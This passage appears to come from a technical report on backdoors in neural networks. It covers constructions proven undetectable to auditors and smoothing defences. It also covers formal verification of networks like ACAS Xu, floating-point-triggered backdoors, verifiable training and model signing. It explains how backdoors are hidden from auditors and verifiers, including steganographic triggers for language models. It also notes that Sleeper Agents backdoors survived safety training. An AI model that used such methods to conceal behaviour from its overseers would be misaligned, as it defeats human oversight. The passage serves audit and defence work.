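Such a search might succeed at this size. The claim that the lattice problems are hard concerns what happens as the dimensions grow, and Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that 64 inputs and a 10-number key are secure. Their experiment shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can make the mechanism work, but the claim that nobody can detect it still depends on the proof.

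### Networks that are scrambled before release

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a much larger class of networks by assuming that every developer, honest or not, obfuscates a network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before and runs about as efficiently, but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or personal data in its training set.

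Under that assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to a network produced by any training method. An auditor with all the weights can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from an obfuscated network without a backdoor, and seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help anyone else use it. This method combines the advantages of the two 2022 constructions.

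The proof requires a powerful form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Cryptographers have candidate methods for it, but those are far too slow to use on a real network, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Buyers can also refuse obfuscated models, and would lose little by doing so, because developers who publish weights today don't obfuscate them in this way. The result is more relevant as a warning that if developers adopt strong obfuscation to protect their secrets, saboteurs could use it to hide backdoors.

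Kalavasis and colleagues sketch a version for language models too. An attacker can hide a key in the last digits of a number, but text has no such digits, so their version also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot reliably find

All the proofs so far concern efficient auditors. An auditor with unlimited time could try every possible key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limit for networks with any number of layers, as long as the networks meet three constraints:

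1. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which compresses n input values into a smaller number, m. Training never changes this matrix.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If two inputs to these layers are far apart, so are the outputs, and if the inputs are close, so are the outputs. The distortion β measures how far a network departs from preserving distances exactly.
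3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Unlike the others, this backdoor produces a collision, a pair of different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated this on a picture of an ankle boot. The model turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that software can compare with other lists. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another random ankle boot was. An attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or get something past a filter.

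The attacker first picks a key z, a random list of 1s and −1s, and then draws the matrix A so that A z is almost zero. A single row shows the idea:

```
row of A:    0.7   −1.2    0.6    0.1
key z:         1      1      1     −1
A z:         0.7  −  1.2  +  0.6  −  0.1  =  0
```

The network's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix A. The numbers in A look random, but the attacker has a secret key, a vector z for which Az is close to zero. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds z to any input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer's output hardly changes, and the remaining layers can't magnify this small difference by much.

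Choosing A in this way slightly changes its distribution. Total variation distance measures the change as the largest advantage that any auditor could have, however long she computes. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, this distance is at most on the order of:

```
√(m / n)
```

If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. An auditor with an advantage of 0.1 who saw honest and backdoored models equally often would be right 55% of the time. The omitted factors could raise the limit above 55%.

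Bogdanov and colleagues also found a fast test that comes close to this limit. It adds up the squares of all the numbers in A. In this example, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because the attacker has nearly removed the part of each row that points along the key. The total varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so the test would be right only about 51.4% of the time. It would become useful if a supplier backdoored many models separately. Over 800 such models, the combined total would be about two standard deviations below the total expected from honest models.

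The backdoor would be pointless if everyone else could find collisions too. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define its strength as a ratio:

```
strength = smallest output difference that an outsider can efficiently find
           / largest output difference that the key's owner gets
```

A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner an ability that outsiders lack. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the strength is at least on the order of:

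```
2^(n/m) / ( √(n·m) · β )
```

For 10,000 values compressed into 100, this is about 10^27 divided by β. But β, the distortion, can be large. A layer that uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, can distort distances by a factor of 100 if the constant is 0.01. Fourteen such layers could bring β to 10^28, and the formula would then guarantee no advantage. The formula covers only the worst case, so the actual strength might still be high.

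The constraint on distortion excludes many common networks. Ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can make different inputs identical without any backdoor. The layers after the first also can't reduce the number of values further, which rules out a network that ends by choosing between ten labels. Networks that produce embeddings fit the theorem better.

### What the owner of the key gains

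Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse what an outsider could do without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the strength of the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 is below 1, so an outsider can efficiently do better than the owner. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over others trying to fool the model.

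The experiment by Collins and colleagues hints at the same problem. Adding a random fake key reversed 48.9% of the model's answers, which the researchers describe as chance level and take as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But an outsider with a copy of the model could try several random keys on an input and keep one that worked. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three keys would work about 87% of the time, roughly as often as the real key did before the researchers tightened the setting.

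An honestly trained network must have the same weakness. If outsiders could efficiently fool backdoored networks of this kind but not honestly trained ones, they could use that difference to detect the backdoor, which the proof rules out. A bank that used such a network to decide on loans would therefore have reason to worry about adversarial examples even if its supplier were honest.

Outsiders can't trigger the signature backdoor, although they may still find adversarial examples that the original classifier already had.

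### How far the proofs reach

| Backdoor | Networks it covers | Auditor it defeats | Can an observer copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box | No |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One training method with one hidden layer | Efficient, white-box | Yes |
| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | Efficient, white-box | No |
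| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Networks that meet the three constraints | Any, white-box, apart from a small advantage | Yes |

None of the white-box results covers the kind of language model that companies release today. Developers train every layer of such a model, so its initial random numbers don't stay fixed as they do in a network with random Fourier features. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it an open problem to hide a backdoor in the initial numbers that would survive ordinary training. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other recent constructions that target practical image classifiers, but their guarantees of undetectability are weaker, and one of those guarantees is based only on experiments.

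The proofs therefore don't contradict the findings of scanners and AI auditors that have detected backdoors in language models. Those backdoors came from methods that leave traces, and auditors can reasonably keep looking for such traces. But the proofs rule out a general promise that anyone with the full weights can determine whether a network has a backdoor. Anyone selling a detection tool with that promise for every kind of network would be claiming to have broken widely used cryptographic assumptions.

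The black-box result is more relevant to current practice because it covers any classifier that a supplier offers only as an online service. The idea probably works for language models too, since a supplier could have a program check each prompt for a hidden signature before passing it to the model. Customers could not discover this through testing. An auditor would have to inspect the supplier's code and weights, and this would help only if the service was actually running them.

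"Undetectable" also refers only to the model, so someone might still notice the backdoor being used. Collins and colleagues point out that their backdoor requires the attacker to add the same key each time they use it. A company that logs its inputs might notice the same unexplained difference in many otherwise unrelated submissions. Signatures would be harder to spot this way because each one depends on the rest of the input.

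### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it, but further training doesn't affect most versions of the signature backdoor. Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would affect the loss. On ordinary examples the signature check always fails, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so training doesn't alter them. Similarly, safety training left the Sleeper Agents backdoors in place because the trigger never appeared during training.

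Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent gradient descent, the usual training method, from changing any part of a network. The attacker combines three copies of the network and uses their majority answer to a yes-or-no question. Changing one weight can alter only one copy's answer, so the majority answer stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone. Here that effect is zero, so no weight changes. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would soon notice that it learned nothing, so an attacker would probably do better to protect only the backdoor.

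Smoothing is more promising. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and averages the answers:

```
smoothed h(x) = average of h(x + noise),   noise with standard deviation σ
```

A key that changes the input by much less than σ then has little effect, because the noisy copies of x and x' largely overlap. If the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that:

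```
| smoothed h(x) − smoothed h(x') |  ≤  3.85 · (distance from x to x') / σ
```

If σ is 40 and the key moves the input by a distance of 1, the answer changes by less than 0.1. The guarantee holds for any network, even if an attacker designed every weight, and requires only black-box access.

Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real distinctions between similar inputs. Under certain assumptions about the data, Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the average error could triple. A user can measure the drop in accuracy on her own data before deciding whether to use averaging. She also has to run the network many times for each answer. By the paper's bound, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs, and getting within 0.01 takes about 74,000.

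Smoothing also requires the user to guess well what the attacker will do. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input, and can add error correction to a signature so that it survives the noise. The user can respond with more noise, but too much makes the model useless. Larger changes are at least easier to notice by other means. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their implementation or check whether their backdoor survived further training.

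Smoothing prevents similar inputs from producing very different outputs. It would not help against the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because their backdoor makes different inputs produce outputs that are too similar, and averaging would not separate those outputs.

If a backdoor depends on tampered random numbers, the user can instead keep the attacker from controlling those numbers by supplying them herself and requiring proof that the training used them.

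## Proving properties of a network and how it was trained

Formal verification, which engineers use on chip designs, also works on some small networks. A program called a verifier can prove that every input within a stated range produces an acceptable output. Such a proof shows that no trigger within that range can cause an unacceptable output, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

The toy login layer is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that nobody can log in without the correct password. She sets `valid` to 0 and lets each of the other three inputs be anything from 0 to 1. The total, k1 − k2 + k3 − 1, can then be as high as 1, and any total above zero grants a login, so the proof fails. The total reaches 1 only for the digits 1, 0, 1, so she also learns the trigger from the failed proof.

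### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose vertical separation.

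Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a verifier to check them. The third property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In symbols:

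```
if     1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,   −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,   ψ ≥ 3.10,
       v_own ≥ 980,   v_int ≥ 960
then   score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores
```

Here ρ is the distance between the two aircraft in feet, and θ is the direction to the other aircraft in radians, with 0 meaning straight ahead. The angle ψ is the other aircraft's heading relative to this one's, and is about 3.14 when the two fly in opposite directions. The speeds v_own and v_int are in feet per second.

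| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower aircraft: "clear" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Aircraft ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Aircraft ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | Held for all | 3.5 |
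| 5. Aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Aircraft far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Aircraft nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Aircraft far away: "clear" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

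In tests on 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36, and ran out of time on the other five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

The failure of property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property did not allow for that.

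### Bounds and case splits

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input within the range that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. ReLUs make this difficult. Each one either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case quickly.

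Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. A network with two ReLUs shows how this works:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),   for x from 0 to 2

ReLU(x)        lies between 0 and 2
ReLU(x − 1)    lies between 0 and 1
f(x)           lies between 0 − 1 = −1  and  2 − 0 = 2
```

The range [−1, 2] is correct but too wide. For f(x) to be −1, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires x = 0, while the second output 1, which requires x = 2. Simple intervals ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x. A verifier can do better by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second ReLU becomes active:

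```
x from 0 to 1:   f(x) = x − 0         =  x,  between 0 and 1
x from 1 to 2:   f(x) = x − (x − 1)   =  1
```

This gives the true range, [0, 1]. The split helps only because the calculation keeps x and x − 1, which partly cancel. With simple intervals, the second half would still give [0, 2].

Most leading verifiers now carry straight-line bounds of this kind through the whole network, and well-chosen lines can make a split unnecessary. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2. Subtracting these lines from x shows that f(x) lies between x/2 and 1, which again gives [0, 1]. If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier splits a ReLU or the input range into two cases and calculates new bounds for each.

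Reluplex starts with values that may break some of the network's rules and repairs the violations one at a time, tightening bounds as it goes. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds settled the rest.

The time a proof takes also depends heavily on the size of the input range. In one test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to a single input could alter a network's advice. Proving that they couldn't took six seconds when each of its values could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

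### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools and 3,618 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won the year before, when seven tools took part, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

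The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but each tool now gets only 116 seconds per task. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1.

The 94% covers only tasks that participants voted into the main track, and most of the networks are small, so it doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allow a change to only one pixel. The competition's vision transformers, whose design is closest to that of a language model, have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters. The largest language model in the tests of Microsoft's backdoor scanner had about 180,000 times that many.

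Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but the network then makes more mistakes. One set of tasks uses classifiers for small photos, trained with a recent method of this kind. One network classified 57% of the photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would stay correct under any change of up to 3% of the brightness range in each pixel. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same photos correctly.

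Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. The winner had one and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a new tool, had 955, partly because a late bug produced invalid counterexamples. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they are higher than the number of false proofs the organizers found. They may still omit some false proofs, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

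Some tasks address this problem by including counterexamples that their designers made hard for ordinary searches to find. An auditor looking for a backdoor is in much the same position as a tool attempting one of these tasks.

An auditor who relies on a verifier also has to trust the verifier's code. An AI agent running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it. The organizers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. The auditor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

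### What the property leaves out

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. Property 3, for instance, applies to aircraft no more than 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, so the proof excludes one absurd answer but doesn't show that the advice comes early enough to help. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with research on whether following the advice prevents collisions.

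For image classifiers, the property usually proved is that no small change to a photo alters the answer. This wouldn't rule out the backdoor in *BadNets* that made a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker, because a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. An auditor could instead try to prove that the answer stays the same whatever colours the pixels in a small square take, with the rest of the photo fixed. But she would need a separate proof for each photo and each position of the square. A square five pixels wide has 784 possible positions in a photo 32 pixels wide and high.

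Language is harder still, because nobody knows how to express a rule such as "never insert a vulnerability" as limits on numbers. The competition's safeNLP tasks show how far research has got. One of the two small networks in these tasks recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that the network gives the right answer for every point in a box around several rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produces the numbers, and it doesn't apply to new rewordings that fall outside the box.

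The competition's new file format can express properties that involve several networks. An auditor with a clean reference network could use it to specify that a suspect network must always give nearly the same output as the reference, much as chip engineers prove that a netlist matches its code. She wouldn't have to think of each kind of misbehaviour in advance, but such proofs take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues tried a related check that compared two copies of the same network on slightly different inputs, and it worked only on small networks.

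An attacker can also make a network harder to verify. Relusplitter, a tool built to create difficult competition tasks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that bounds alone can't settle. A saboteur could do the same, and the auditor's verifier might then run out of time. The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed is an extreme case. A verifier would have to forge a signature to find its trigger, so the best an auditor could realistically expect is no answer.

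### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's

Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds numbers. Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Its output never falls when its input rises in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

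Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to build backdoors triggered by the computer running the network instead of by the input. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 down to 2^24 at the lower precision. A neuron that calculates such a sum can therefore give different outputs on different machines, and the rest of the network can behave differently depending on that output. One of their networks recognized 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

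Other versions responded to the order in which the computer added numbers, which can change with the hardware, the software and the number of images in a batch. On the same graphics processor, one network got almost every image wrong when it processed them one at a time but worked normally when it processed ten at once.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on these networks. All of them caught the version that depended on batch size, and four caught a harder version, which the researchers attributed to luck. None caught the backdoor that responded to precision or the hardest one that responded to the order of addition.

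One objection to the last result is that the backdoor did not activate in any of the eight set-ups the researchers tried, so a buyer using one of them would not have been harmed. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all. The objection doesn't apply to the precision backdoor, because changing from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers is common and that backdoor worked as designed.

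The proof has to match the deployed system's precision, rounding and order of operations, which is realistic only if that system always calculates in the same way. Running the verifier with more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that matches the deployed system's arithmetic.

Rounding also causes verifiers to give conflicting results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it breaks the property without any tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed version of the software. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on the accumulated error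 do not guarantee a correct result.

### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor who can't prove enough about a finished model can ask for evidence of how its developer trained it. If she can confirm that certain code and data produced the weights, she can review that code and sample the data, both of which people can read. This is the idea behind verifiable training, the counterpart of reproducible builds for ordinary software. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the auditor repeats only parts of it:

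1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the code and the random seed, the number from which a program generates all the random choices in training. He does this by publishing a hash of each, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if he changed anything.
2. During training, he saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes their hashes too.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of the intervals. For each one, she loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares her result with the next checkpoint.

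Random checks are likely to expose a training history that is largely invented. If 300 of 1,000 intervals are false, checking ten gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. But an attacker can plant a backdoor in a single interval, for instance by editing a few neurons as in the Lazarus study, and ten random checks would have only a 1% chance of finding it. The auditor can improve these odds by always repeating the last interval and any in which the weights changed unusually. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking the largest changes, though an attacker who knows this can spread the edit over many steps.

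In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that require less computation. They use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince someone else which data produced a model. One of their tests relies on the fact that a model does slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the trainer claims to have just used, the trainer probably didn't use it. The auditor only has to run the checkpoints, not repeat the training. Their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known from research on proof of learning.

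This test is better at detecting false claims about large amounts of data than at detecting a few secret additions. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples for their length-triggered backdoor, which would probably have little effect on an average over a whole interval. Repeating the exact training steps could reveal them if the auditor happened to choose an interval that included them.

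Neither check helps if the trainer openly commits to poisoned data. The auditor would repeat the training correctly and get the same backdoor, so someone still has to examine the data.

### Who chooses the random numbers

The trainer must not be free to choose the random numbers used in training, because even an exact repeat of the training would not expose the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in them.

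Requiring the trainer to generate all the random numbers from a short seed with a standard program prevents most of this. In the version that Collins and colleagues built, each of 1,200 lists of random numbers had to satisfy a condition that about one in five honest lists meets. For any given key, a standard generator would produce 1,200 suitable lists in a row about once in 10^839 attempts, so the attacker could not find a working seed.

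The trainer could still try many seeds and keep the one whose initial weights or order of examples suited him best. The auditor can prevent this by supplying the seed. She must do so only after the trainer has committed to the code and data, because otherwise he could adapt them to the seed. If outsiders don't trust the auditor either, the two can each contribute a number and calculate the seed from both. The trainer commits to his number before he sees hers, so neither controls the result.

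### Hardware that doesn't repeat itself

The same effects of rounding and order of operations that Szász and colleagues exploited make training hard to repeat exactly. Small differences between graphics processors grow over many training steps, so an auditor who insists on an exact match would reject honest trainers. If she allows some tolerance, an attacker can try to fit a false record within it, and researchers have shown that this works against proof of learning.

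Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get exact matches. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each step, which removes most of the differences. If two machines get 3.1999 and 3.2001, for example, both round to 3. But 3.4999 and 3.5001 round to different whole numbers, so the trainer records which way he rounded the borderline cases and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The extra digits and records require more computation and storage, and both models are tiny by current standards.

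### Cryptographic proofs of training

A trainer can also prove cryptographically that they carried out every training step correctly. The auditor then doesn't need to repeat any of the training, and the trainer can keep the data and weights secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system and tests it on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been. Producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step, with only 16 images per step. At that rate, producing a proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

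The proof shows that the trainer used the data he committed to, but if he keeps that data secret, the auditor can't check it for poisoned examples.

### Signatures and records of origin

Signing a model takes much less computation than proving how it was trained, but it doesn't prove anything about the training. The publisher calculates a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. If a user gets the same hashes and the signature is valid, the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them.

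The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a tool that signs all of a model's files together, so nobody can swap one of them unnoticed. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a service that links each signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. Publishers use it mainly for photos, videos and other media.

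A user still has to know which signer to expect. In a 2023 demonstration mentioned by Zeng and colleagues, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, which had made the original. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. Mithril could have signed it with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. A hash alone provides even less assurance because, as Tanveer points out, whoever supplies a malicious model can also supply a matching hash.

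A valid signature from a maintainer doesn't show that a release is free of backdoors. Jia Tan signed the backdoored releases of XZ Utils, and the signatures were valid because Tan was a maintainer. If users check signatures, signing does help against intruders who replace a file without having the key, as happened with the vsFTPd file server in 2011.

A trainer can also sign the hashes that he publishes during verifiable training. If an auditor later repeats an interval of the training and gets different weights, the trainer can't deny that the false record was his, because he signed it.
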